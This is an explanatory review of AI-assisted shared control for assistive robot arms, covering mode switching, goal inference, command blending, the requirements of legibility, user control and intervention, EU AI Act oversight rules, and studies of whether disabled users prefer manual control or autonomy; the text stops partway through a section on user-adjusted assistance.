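# Legibility, user control and intervention in AI-assisted shared control of robots

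## How does an AI share control of a robot with its user?

In shared control, a person and an AI both determine how a robot moves. In assistive robotics, the robot is typically an arm on a wheelchair that helps someone with little use of their own arms eat, drink or open a drawer. The user steers it with a joystick or an even simpler device. The AI compensates for the device's limits, either by changing which movement each push produces or by adding movement of its own. *Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* (Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues, 2023) names three challenges in designing such systems: the user has to understand what the AI is doing (legibility), have the final say (user control) and be able to step in when the AI makes a mistake (intervention).

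Shared control lies between manual teleoperation, in which the person commands every movement, and full autonomy, in which the robot does the task alone. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers built systems that inferred the operator's task from their inputs and adjusted the commands to suit. "Shared autonomy" came into robotics nearly twenty years later, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms*, describe a spectrum from systems that only slightly adjust the user's steering to systems in which the user indicates an object and the arm picks it up unaided.

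### Seven movements and a two-way joystick

A wheelchair user might use a joystick to control a robot arm that picks up a cup from a table. A degree of freedom (DoF) is one independent way in which a robot or an input device can move. The arm's hand can move sideways, forward and back, and up and down. It can also turn about three axes (roll, pitch and yaw), and its fingers can open and close. These are seven DoFs, the minimum that Pascher and colleagues give for picking up and placing objects anywhere in three-dimensional space. The joystick has two DoFs, left-right and forward-back.

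Two axes cannot drive seven movements at once, so the manufacturer divides the movements into groups. Each group has its own input mapping, the rule that determines which robot movement each movement of the input device produces. These mappings are called modes, and the user presses a button to switch between them (mode switching). Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues programmed a standard version for this combination of arm and joystick in *In Time and Space* (2023). Mode 1 moves the hand in the horizontal plane. Mode 2 moves it up and down and rolls it, mode 3 controls yaw and pitch, and mode 4 opens and closes the fingers. Pressing the button in mode 4 returns the user to mode 1.

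To pick up the cup, the user might bring the hand near it in mode 1, press once and lower the hand, then press again and turn the wrist so that the fingers face the cup. The last few centimetres need horizontal movement, which takes two more presses to reach. Closing the fingers takes another three presses, and lifting the cup another two. That is nine presses if nothing goes wrong. If the user lowers the hand a little too far, they have to cycle through the modes again.

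Simpler devices make this worse. Some people who cannot use a joystick steer with a head array (a set of switches around the headrest) or a sip-and-puff switch (a tube they suck or blow on). Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, point out that a one-dimensional device needs six modes just to position and orient the hand, and a seventh for the fingers. In their pilot study with 8 people with spinal cord injury and 12 uninjured people, participants tended to rate trials with more mode switches as harder, although the correlation was weaker in the injured group (0.26 against 0.49). Harder tasks may need more mode switches, so the correlation alone does not show that switching makes them hard.

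*Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) gives better evidence of the burden of switching modes. Six able-bodied people used a commercial arm and a three-axis joystick, which needs only three modes, to dial a phone number, pour water and unscrew a jar. They spent 17.4% of the time changing modes. They averaged more than 100 switches each in about half an hour, and did not get significantly faster at switching. Three people who used such an arm at home every day told the researchers that simple tasks such as eating took too many movements, and that they often gave up and left these tasks to a caregiver.

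### Changing what the joystick does

An AI can take over some of this work by choosing the mapping. *AdaptiX*, a software framework for testing such systems (Pascher, Goldau and colleagues, 2023), represents the mapping as a table of numbers between −1 and 1. For a seven-DoF arm, the full table has seven rows, one for each robot movement, and seven columns, one for each movement of an imaginary seven-way input device. A real two-axis joystick uses two columns at a time, and pushing along an axis moves the robot in the proportions listed in that axis's column.

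In ordinary manual control, each column has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so each joystick axis drives one robot movement. Switching modes replaces the two active columns with others. But a column can also combine movements. With (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), one push moves the hand diagonally across the table. With a negative number in the third place and some rotation in the sixth, the same push also lowers the hand and turns it towards the cup. The user would then do in one movement what previously took three modes.

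The mildest form of help only automates the switching between modes. Herlant and colleagues assigned a time to each key press and each mode switch, then used Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the fastest route through a network, to compute which mode leads to the goal soonest from every position. The robot switches modes when it enters a region where another mode is faster. They tested this on a simulated two-mode robot that moves in a plane. People who steered the same robot by hand were in the time-optimal mode between 73% and 93% of the time, depending on the obstacles, so the model fits what users do reasonably well. The method is harder to extend to a whole arm because the computation grows very quickly with the number of DoFs.

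Adaptive DoF mapping composes new columns to suit the situation. In the version that the Bremen roboticists Goldau and Frese proposed, a camera on the gripper sends its picture to a neural network trained on recordings of people without motor impairments doing everyday tasks with the arm and a more capable input device. The software uses the network's output to derive a set of mixed movements and ranks them by how likely they are to be useful. Pascher and colleagues replaced the network with a script that was written for one task and offers five mappings. The top suggestion combines travel, rotation and finger movement towards the target. The others are a sideways correction, travel alone, rotation alone, and opening or closing the fingers. Because each suggestion is a single combined movement, the user needs only one joystick axis and a button to choose. Other researchers offer no list and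 instead train a network to compress an arm's movements into a few input dimensions.

In all of these systems, the arm moves only when the user moves the joystick, but the user cannot see how joystick movements map to arm movements. The joystick looks and feels the same in every mode, and a push that lowers the hand in one mode may turn it in another. This problem predates AI. The arm that Herlant and colleagues studied shows its current mode as a pattern of four small lights, and employees of its manufacturer told them that losing track of the mode can be "a real nightmare". With fixed modes, a user can memorize the order. When an AI generates the next mapping from a camera image, there is no order to memorize, and without some display the user has to push the joystick to find out what the mapping does.

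### Inferring the goal from the joystick

The other way to help is to alter the movement. To do this, the AI needs some idea of the user's goal. It could ask the user, but *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) notes that goals often form a continuum (where to set an object down, how large a bite to cut) and that earlier work found explicit instructions hamper collaboration. Most systems therefore use intent inference, in which the AI estimates the goal from the user's inputs and from what is in the scene.

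Suppose a bottle stands straight ahead of the hand and the cup stands to the right. The AI holds a probability for each, and these probabilities together are its belief. Each joystick movement changes the belief by Bayes' rule, which Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, apply in this form:

P(goal | inputs) = P(inputs | goal) × P(goal) / sum of the same product over all goals

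P(goal) is the probability of a goal before the user gives any inputs. P(inputs | goal) is the probability that a user with that goal would steer this way, and calculating it requires a model of the user. Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer roughly efficiently, so the probability of a sequence of inputs falls exponentially with its cost. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) give the intuition for a similar model. If the user's path so far would be a long detour on the way to an object, that object is probably not the goal.

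In an example with invented numbers, the hand starts nearer to the bottle, so the AI begins with a probability of 0.8 for the bottle and 0.2 for the cup. The user then pushes right. A person who wants the cup would make that push with probability 0.6, and a person who wants the bottle would make it with probability 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the cup and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the bottle. Dividing each product by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.43 for the cup and 0.57 for the bottle. The bottle is still more likely, but a second push to the right raises the cup's probability to 0.69, and a third raises it to 0.87.

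The update must count only the user's inputs, not the path the robot actually takes. Otherwise, as Javdani and colleagues warn, the robot's own movement towards the bottle would count as evidence that the user wants the bottle, so acting on the estimate would raise it further. An object missing from the list of candidates has probability zero, and because the update multiplies that probability, it stays at zero however long the user pushes towards the object.

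Many systems get their list of objects from the programmer. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes its own list. A depth camera on the arm's wrist records the scene, a pretrained detector counts the objects, and a clustering algorithm finds the centre of each. In a study with 18 users, a comparison system that relied on a wrong or incomplete list hindered and frustrated people. The paper's system scores each object by how well the user's push points towards it and how close the robot's hand is to it, instead of using Bayes' rule. Proximity carries more than twice the weight of direction (0.7 against 0.3), so a nearby bottle can outscore a cup that the user is steering straight at.

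### Blending two commands into one movement

Once the AI has a likely goal, it computes a command of its own, for instance a step straight towards that object. Blending adds this command to the user's, each with a weight:

output = (1 − α) × user command + α × robot command

The AI's share of control, α, ranges from 0, where the user steers the robot alone (manual teleoperation), to 1, where the AI steers alone.

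Just after the first push, the user is pushing right, a command of (1, 0), where the first number stands for right and the second for forward. The AI still ranks the bottle as the most likely target and commands forward motion, (0, 1). With α at 0.25, the output is 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (0.75, 0.25). The table gives the output for three values of α and how far the hand would travel in two seconds if both commands stayed the same and full speed were 5 cm per second.

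| Robot's share α | Output (right, forward) | Movement in two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 7.5 cm right, 2.5 cm forward |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 cm right, 5 cm forward |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | 2.5 cm right, 7.5 cm forward |

The user's push is the same in each case. In the first, the hand follows the push with a slight drift. In the last, it heads for the bottle, but more slowly than it would under either command alone, because the commands point in different directions. If they were exactly opposed and α were 0.5, the hand would not move.

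The formula comes from Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, then at Carnegie Mellon University, who described it most fully in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). The paper shows, among other things, that many of the kinds of assistance engineers had already invented can be written as the same sum with a different rule for α. If a robot takes over completely near the target, α jumps from 0 to 1. If it helps more as its prediction becomes more certain but never takes over, α rises and then levels off below 1.

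The rule for α, called the arbitration function, largely determines the user's experience. An early test in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) compared a timid rule, which levelled off, with an aggressive one that took control as soon as the robot's confidence passed a minimum. Eight students used their own arm movements to steer a robot towards the farther of two objects. The researchers varied the difficulty of the grasps and, in half of the tasks, made the robot initially head for the wrong object. On hard tasks with the right target, everyone preferred the aggressive rule. With the wrong target, they clearly preferred the timid one, which was also faster. On easy tasks with the right target, opinions split, and some students accepted a slightly longer time to feel more in control.

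Eight students is a small sample, but the cause of the bad cases is clear. Confidence in that experiment depended only on distance, so it rose as the user's arm came closer to the robot's chosen target, whether or not that target was right. If the AI had wrongly chosen the bottle, a user who had to pass it to reach the cup would raise α.

Later designs guard against this. Belsare and colleagues cap α at 0.8, so the user's input always has some effect. *BlenDAgger* (2026), which uses blending to let people correct a robot while it learns a task, raises the user's share when the user's command diverges from the robot's, when the robot's prediction is uncertain, or when the user pushes hard. It also computes separate shares for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation. In the cup example, the AI could keep turning the wrist while the user regains control of where the hand goes.

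Blending averages two plans without checking the result, and the average of two good plans can be a bad one. No choice of α removes this weakness altogether. Suppose the bottle stands between the hand and the cup. The user steers around it on the left, (−1, 1), and the AI on the right, (1, 1). With equal weights the output is (0, 1), which sends the hand straight into the bottle. Javdani and colleagues raise this objection, which they credit to the roboticist Trautman. They also object that a blending system usually waits to help until one goal is clearly the most likely. When they had people use a robot arm to pick up bites of food, a system of this kind helped for only 31% of the time and took 29 seconds on average to begin.

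Their alternative is to choose each action by considering all the objects the user might want. For each possible movement, the AI estimates the remaining cost of reaching each object, weights it by that object's probability, and moves to lower the total. If the cup and the bottle are both some way ahead, moving forward brings the hand closer to both, so the AI can help before it knows which one the user wants. In their 2015 study, people grasped objects faster and with less joystick input using this method, but they tended to prefer ordinary blending and gave the loss of control as a reason.

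With either method, the user sees the arm move and has to guess why. The inferred goal and α are numbers in the software, and the user cannot work them out from the movement because different combinations look much alike. If the user pushes right and the arm moves diagonally at 45 degrees, the AI may be heading straight forward with a share of 0.5, or 30 degrees to the right of forward with a share of 0.73. The hand moves about a quarter faster in the second case, but few users could be expected to interpret that difference. Letting go of the joystick does not resolve the ambiguity either. In the system that Belsare and colleagues built, a centred joystick adds nothing to the sum and the robot's part remains, so the arm carries on towards whichever object currently has the highest score.

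## What are the three requirements, and where do they come from?

Pascher and colleagues wrote the three requirements for an AI that can switch modes for the user. They ask for legibility because a system that changed the input mapping without notice or explanation would seem unpredictable. User control means that the user has the final say over the mapping. For intervention, users need to expect mistakes, be able to step in and, ideally, be able to get the AI to reconsider its choice of mode. An off switch is enough for stepping in, but getting the AI to reconsider is harder because something has to change before it will choose a different mode.

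The paper calls the three requirements "challenges". They summarise what the four researchers learned from building the AdaptiX framework, from sketching and testing displays, and from two experiments with adaptive mappings. Each project tested part of the problem, for instance whether arrows help people anticipate a new mapping, or whether vibrations on the hand can convey a direction in three dimensions. None of the experiments compared a system that meets all three requirements with systems that lack one of them. Intervention has the least support, because the paper offers only ideas that the group was still exploring, and its conclusion says much remains to be done on it. The list is therefore experienced designers' judgement about what goes wrong, which may well be right but was not derived from a test of what users need.

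An overview that three of the same authors published earlier in 2023 groups the same concerns differently. Kronhardt and colleagues end with three pieces of advice for designers. The first, "Less is More", is to start with few options and simple movements and add more as each person's abilities allow. The second, "Pick-and-Place Matters", is to get picking up and setting down right before trying anything more complex. The third, "Communicating Intent", is to make a robot whose plans the user can follow, and a single sentence under this heading covers the ability to interfere. User control has no heading of its own and appears only as the goal that complexity threatens.

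The later paper repeats much of this text almost word for word, placing the first two pieces of advice under user control and the third under legibility. Its discussion of intervention is new. Because both papers draw on the same experience, their agreement adds little weight. They also differ on the results of the group's first experiment. According to the overview, adaptive mapping reduced mode switches but not time or workload, while the later paper reports that it reduced all three in both experiments.

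Another drawback of the rearrangement is that "Less is More" is no longer at the top of the list, even though it conflicts with everything that replaced it. Legibility adds a display to the interface, user control adds a way to accept or decline, and intervention adds a way to correct. Someone who steers with one joystick and one button has to use those same few inputs for all of this.

### Older guidelines from cockpits and cars

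These ideas are older than AI-assisted robot arms. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote that designers of automation should assume that errors will happen, keep the operator continually informed and involved, and allow for the worst situations. Charles Billings, writing about aviation in 1997, called for "human-centered automation", in which people are always in control and people and machines understand each other's intent. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, condensed this literature into four guidelines. The operator should always remain in control, with smooth shifts between levels of automation; receive continuous feedback about what the automation does and its limits; interact with it continuously; and get better performance or less work out of it.

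Their own way of meeting the guidelines is to let the person and the automation push on the same control. In a car with this assistance, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the software's target angle. The driver feels the force and can follow it, ignore it or push back, and the position of the wheel steers the car. As long as the motor is weaker than the driver, the driver can always override it.

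The first guideline corresponds to user control and the second to legibility. Intervention has no separate guideline because a driver in such a car intervenes simply by pushing harder. An AI that proposes input mappings works in discrete steps, so the user needs a separate way to object. Many people who use assistive arms also could not overpower a motorized joystick, and a sip-and-puff switch offers nothing to push against, so these users need another way to override the AI.

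None of the three requirements matches the fourth guideline. A robot arm could be perfectly legible, leave every decision to its user, accept every correction, and still be slower than switching modes by hand. Pascher and colleagues measure time and workload in their experiments but include neither in their requirements.

Short-term experiments in cars support the approach. Griffiths and Gillespie found that a force-assisted wheel improved lane following by at least 30% and cut the visual demand on drivers by about 29%. Abbink and colleagues found very little evidence about trust, overreliance and loss of skill over months of use. Although they had built several of these systems, they only hypothesized that people catch automation errors more easily by feel than through alerts. The field did not settle on their four guidelines either. Seven years later, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018)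 reported in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* that there was little consensus on how to design or evaluate shared control, or even on what the term means.

### Why none of the three replaces another

Suppose a driver wants to steer around an object on the road, but a lane-keeping wheel pulls back towards the middle of the lane. The driver understands what the wheel is doing but can't override it if the motor is stronger. Abbink and colleagues point out that such a system is in effect an autopilot, which the driver can at most switch off. Griffiths and Gillespie kept the force low so that drivers could still change lanes. Even so, drivers who had to avoid objects in the middle of their path worked harder and hit more of them than drivers without assistance. They could override the wheel, but doing so took effort just when they needed to avoid an object.

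In the opposite case, a user can refuse but cannot tell when to. De Stigter and colleagues designed a flight control in which the automation flies its own course whenever the pilot keeps the stick centred. Moving the stick adds the pilot's command to the automation's, so the pilot can counter it at any time. But the pilot feels the automation's actions as disturbances to resist, not as guidance. Abbink and colleagues expect pilots to find it hard to know when and how to disagree, because the automation's commands to the aircraft are unclear. They argue this from the design and did not measure it. The same concern applies to a robot arm that blends commands, where the user can also add a command at any time without seeing the automation's.

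The last gap appears in adaptive DoF mapping. Suppose the gripper's camera shows a cup and a bottle, and the network suggests a mapping that leads to the bottle. An arrow shows where the gripper would go, and the user, who wants the cup, declines. So far the system is both legible and under the user's control. But the network bases its suggestion on the camera image, so while the gripper stays still, the suggestion stays the same. Pascher and colleagues warn that users can get stuck like this when the network offers nothing useful or has several objects to choose from. The user can still reach the cup by switching modes manually, but then loses the AI's help. The intervention requirement therefore extends to making the AI reconsider, and the group's main idea for this is to let the user change the camera's view.

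### Final say or silent consent?

Pascher and colleagues do not apply their second requirement, user control, consistently. When they discuss it, they doubt that automatic remapping is desirable and report good results from a design that lets users compare the current mapping with a suggested one and switch only if they want to. Later, when they discuss intervention, they recommend that the AI work with "implicit user consent until intervention". They call this the most efficient approach because leaving every decision to the user takes attention and time.

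They call it a "four-eye principle", which is a loose use of the term. In a bank, the four-eyes principle means that two people have to approve a payment before it goes out. With implicit consent, the AI goes ahead without waiting for approval, and the user intervenes only if they spot a mistake.

The two passages can be reconciled if "final say" means a veto. A veto, however, is worth only as much as the user's chance of noticing the error and reacting in time. A rough calculation shows what each rule costs per suggestion:

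asking first = a

acting unless stopped = p × [d × s + (1 − d) × m]

Here a is the time it takes to approve a suggestion, p is the proportion of suggestions that are wrong, and d is the proportion of wrong ones that the user catches. Stopping the AI takes time s, and undoing a missed error takes time m.

In an invented example, approving a suggestion takes 2 seconds, one suggestion in ten is wrong, and the user catches 80% of the wrong ones. Stopping the robot takes 3 seconds and undoing a missed error takes 20. If the robot acts unless stopped, the user spends an average of 0.1 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20) = 0.64 seconds per suggestion, less than a third of the time needed if the robot asks first. If the user catches only half of the errors and a missed one means a spilled drink and a minute of cleaning up, the average rises to 0.1 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 60) = 3.15 seconds, and asking first takes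 less time.

The calculation makes both rules look better than they are. It assumes that a user who has to approve each suggestion catches every error, but people can press "yes" out of habit. It also leaves out the effort of watching an AI that acts by itself. Some errors, such as spilling hot tea in someone's lap, can't be converted into seconds.

Even so, it shows that the better rule depends on what the AI is changing. A new input mapping moves nothing until the user pushes the joystick, so the user can usually correct a wrong one after a short push. In blending, the arm may already be moving towards the wrong object when the user notices. Silent consent is therefore harder to defend for blending than for a new mapping, especially when the arm is carrying a fork towards someone's face. The better rule also depends on the user's physical abilities. A person who operates a single switch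 slowly may prefer approving with ten unhurried presses to vetoing with one urgent press, because a veto has a deadline.

Pascher and colleagues report no experiment that compares the two rules. The closest evidence in Abbink and colleagues is from general research on automation, which distinguishes systems that change their own level of automation from those in which the operator initiates the change. Miller and Parasuraman expected operator-initiated changes to bring similar benefits with fewer pitfalls, since the operator stays more involved. Abbink and colleagues add that a system that initiates the change has to keep the operator informed of the current level, and that people may still lose track of what it is doing or miss its failures. If that holds for robot arms, silent consent saves button presses but makes legibility more important, because a user who misses the display also misses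 the chance to object.

### The same demands in European law

The EU's AI Act contains a similar list. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output, which together come close to legibility. They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, as user control would require. They must also be able to intervene or to stop the system in a safe state.

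Article 14 of the Act does not require providers to let the overseer steer the AI towards a better answer, which is the second half of the intervention requirement. An arm that stops safely with the cup in mid-air could satisfy the stop rule without helping its user drink.

Article 14 also has a different purpose, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A caregiver with a stop button might be one of the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" under the article. Pascher and colleagues want the person in the wheelchair to decide, since the arm is meant to support that person's independence.

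Unlike the three requirements, Article 14 addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must be able to remain aware of this bias, which could make a veto worthless. But awareness may be a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and the choice between approval and silent consent is one such design decision. The Act prescribes neither rule for AI systems in general. Article 14 requires a real four-eyes principle only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses by police and border authorities.

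### Does Article 14 cover assistive robot arms?

No manufacturer of an assistive arm has to follow the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems yet, and some arms may never come under them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which is the category relevant to robot arms. Models on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly.

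The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two conditions for classifying AI in products as high-risk. The AI must be a regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and that product must require an assessment by an independent body. Under the July amendments, software that merely assists the user does not serve a safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of lane assistance in cars, which the manufacturer may intend as a convenience but which could injure someone by making a sudden wrong turn. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI that moves a robot arm next to a person's face, although the draft's examples include no assistive arm.

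Whether an arm needs an independent assessment depends on how the manufacturer brings it to market. For medical devices, it depends on the risk class, according to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025). AI in most Class I devices, the lowest class, is not high-risk, because no independent body has to assess them, but AI in devices of Class IIa and above is. If the arm counts as machinery instead, Article 14 will not apply to it directly, because the July amendments moved machinery to a separate regime. The Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

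Medical devices could go the same way. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk requirements should no longer apply to them automatically, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the revision in December. The member states' governments also have to agree to it.

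A person using the arm at home has no duties under the Act, because its obligations for deployers, the people and organizations that put an AI system to use, exempt anyone acting in a purely personal capacity, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows. Article 14 lets a provider build oversight into the product or leave some measures to the deployer. Only the first option is reliable with a private user at home, so the provider has to build the display, the override and the stop function into the arm before delivery.

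## Do people who rely on assistive robots want to keep control?

Researchers often justify shared control by what disabled people want. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) makes the usual argument that steering a robot arm or wheelchair entirely by hand is often impractical and slow, but that a fully autonomous device can leave its user feeling disempowered and vulnerable when it misinterprets what they want. The second claim is about preferences, but it covers only cases where the device makes mistakes. If those mistakes are why people feel disempowered, a more reliable robot might satisfy them as well as a joystick would.

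"Control" covers several things that a user might want separately. Someone eating with a robot's help may want to choose the next bite, decide when the fork comes, set its speed or stop it, but not want to steer it. When users say they want control, that supports giving them a joystick only if they mean steering.

### The wish for time alone

For *Recommendations for the Development of a Robotic Drinking and Eating Aid* (2021), Pascher, Baumeister and colleagues visited 15 people in Germany who needed help to eat and drink. Ten had a spinal cord injury, two had locked-in syndrome, and one each had multiple sclerosis, a muscle disease and a joint condition present from birth. The researchers interviewed them, filmed them eating and drinking with their caregivers, and showed them a 3D video of a robot arm bringing a glass of water up to the viewer's face. One woman already used a joystick-controlled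 robot arm for nearly all her daily activities, but none of the participants tried a robot as part of the study.

Baumeister, Gardo and colleagues (2021) also report on these visits in *The Importance of Participatory Design for the Development of Assistive Robotic Arms*. Most participants received care around the clock and found it exhausting always to have someone nearby. They said they could spend several hours a day alone if they could drink without asking for every sip.

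*Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues, 2024) reports from interviews and observations that participants wanted time without caregivers, were wary of the failures of fully autonomous robots, and always wanted to be in control of robotic aids. The team developed its adaptive DoF mapping in response and later tested a prototype with 24 visitors to a rehabilitation trade fair.

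The wish for time alone is a wish to be away from other people, so an arm that fetched the cup by itself would satisfy it too, and perhaps better. Baumeister and colleagues point out that people who steer an arm with their chin or mouth cannot eat or drink while they do so. The three daily users whom Herlant and colleagues interviewed had full manual control but still relied on a caregiver at meals.

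The wish to be in control of the robot is more relevant, but most of these people had seen the robot only on video. Pascher (2024) later drew a more open conclusion from the visits. In his doctoral thesis, *An Interaction Design for AI-enhanced Assistive Human-Robot Collaboration*, he advises designers to consider which way of working each user prefers, from high-level commands to steering with a joystick.

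Wariness about failures also differs between users and caregivers. In the home interviews, people said that teething problems or safety issues would stop them from using a robot. But in three workshops in 2019 with 11 disabled people, two parents, four paid assistants and several professionals, Baumeister and colleagues found that the disabled participants were much more willing to take risks than their caregivers, as long as they regained some privacy. The disabled participants cited Germany's high safety standards and said they could phone for help. The assistants did not trust the robot and wanted to stay within reach. Researchers who ask caregivers to speak for users would probably overestimate how cautious the users are.

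### Three weeks with a robot arm

Pascher's thesis also cites an experiment by Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues (2012), *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, and reports that people who steered a robot by hand were "markedly" more satisfied. Ten people with spinal cord injuries trained to use a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks, according to an earlier conference report by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*.

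The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The manual group controlled the position and orientation of the robot's gripper. The autonomous group clicked on an object in the image from the gripper's camera, and the arm then moved to the object and grasped it. Both groups fetched the same six everyday objects from a shelf at counter height and another near the floor. Most participants used a trackball and a large switch, and one with very little arm movement used speech.

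The clearest difference was in effort, which the researchers measured by counting commands. The autonomous group needed significantly fewer than the manual group. The conference report also describes the autonomous group as faster, but the journal article reports that both groups took about the same time by the end of the three weeks, by which point the manual group had improved considerably with practice.

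An occupational therapist measured satisfaction with a questionnaire on how the device affected participants' sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem. On a scale from −3 to +3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00. Manual users scored higher on adaptability (2.70 against 2.13) and competence (2.18 against 1.97) but lower on self-esteem (1.70 against 1.90). The conference report gives no significance test for these differences.

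A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming five people in each group, gives a difference in overall satisfaction of 0.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +1.0. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate advantage for autonomy, no difference, or a clear advantage for manual control, so "markedly higher" is not a fair description of the result. With so few people and this much variation, the true difference would have to be about a full point for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The autonomous group already averaged 2 on a scale that ends at 3, so an advantage that large for manual control would put the manual group's average near the maximum score.

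Kim and colleagues report that autonomy reduced effort without a corresponding increase in satisfaction. This is a useful warning to engineers who assume that people will be happier with a robot that is easier to use. But the questionnaire did not ask who should be in control, and each participant had used only one mode, so none could compare the two from experience. In the exit interviews, users thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also said they liked being in charge in manual mode.

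In the conference report, people in the autonomous group who had to give more commands were less satisfied, with a correlation of −0.90. In the manual group, the correlation was only −0.30. Kim and colleagues conclude that people forgive their own poor performance more readily than the robot's. This is plausible and would explain why a few errors could turn people against autonomy. However, one or two unusual participants can produce a strong correlation in a group of five, and a gap this large between two such small groups could easily arise by chance.

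A pilot study like this can show that people with serious injuries can learn to use a robotic arm in a few sessions, and it can detect a large difference in effort, but it cannot establish whether they are happier when they steer the arm themselves.

### Does a feeding robot ask too many questions?

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) compared levels of autonomy more directly, because each participant tried several. In a laboratory, ten power-wheelchair users ate pieces of fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. In the low-autonomy version, the user picked a fruit and then made three more decisions: whether the fork should go in vertically or at an angle, whether it should present the food level or tilted, and when it should approach. In each of three partially autonomous versions, the robot made one of these three decisions instead.

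The participants also tried each partially autonomous version with a deliberate error, and the robot recovered on its second attempt. Another eight people with motor impairments watched videos of an actor using the same versions and answered similar questions online.

Neither group's ratings differed significantly between the levels of autonomy. On average, people tended to prefer the low-autonomy version to versions that made errors, and they agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous robot they had used earlier. Automating a single decision did not noticeably reduce that effort. The laboratory participants said they would tolerate average error rates of about 30% for picking up food and 25% for bringing it to the mouth in exchange for more autonomy. Nobody noticed the third type of error, in which the robot waited five seconds too long before approaching.

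The paper concludes that more autonomy is not always better, since participants did not prefer partial to low autonomy. This is a reasonable warning to engineers, but it is easy to misread as a preference for control. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) lists the feeding study among works that "highlight user preferences for lower robot autonomy", although the study found no significant preference in either direction.

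Strong but opposite preferences can cancel out in an average, so failing to find a difference does not show that people are indifferent either. If half of the participants rated low autonomy one point higher than partial autonomy and the other half rated it one point lower, the averages would be equal even though every participant had a preference. The comments suggest something like this. One man with a very high spinal cord injury disliked the step-by-step questions and wanted to give "one command and then I want the robot to decide everything else", except for the speed. Another participant thought that "autonomous mode is better for most things unless there was an error", in which case the robot could ask how to proceed.

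Ten people may also be too few to reveal a modest preference. But in the same laboratory's study of interfaces, the same ten participants rated voice commands significantly higher than a web page when they ate alone, and the web page higher when they ate in company. An equally strong and widely shared preference for making decisions would probably have shown up too.

The comparison was also narrow. All versions moved the arm without the user steering it, so the choice was between making three decisions per bite and making two. One participant, who owned a robot arm without autonomous features, estimated that steering it to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half. The researchers had also tuned the robot so that whatever the user chose would succeed, while they made the autonomous versions fail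 sometimes. This should have favoured the low-autonomy version, since users would sometimes make wrong choices in daily life.

In the version with automatic timing, the robot approached when its camera saw the user's mouth open, a cue the team had learned from caregivers. The online participants rated this version highest among the error-free versions with partial autonomy. The researchers suggest that its automation was the easiest to see on video. But users can also open their mouths to tell the robot to come. *Control Without Control* (2026) argues that users may feel in control of an autonomous robot that responds to natural signals like this, even if they never give it an explicit command. Some users may therefore have felt in control when the researchers counted the robot as acting autonomously.

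### When users set the amount of help

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let people choose their own level of assistance. Four men with spinal cord injuries and 13 uninjured people steered a robot arm with a joystick, and the system blended their commands with its own. Participants tried steering alone, then tried three preset levels of help, and then could ask an operator for "more", "less" or "a little more". The operator adjusted how confident the robot had to be before it helped, how quickly its share of control then rose, and how large that share could become.

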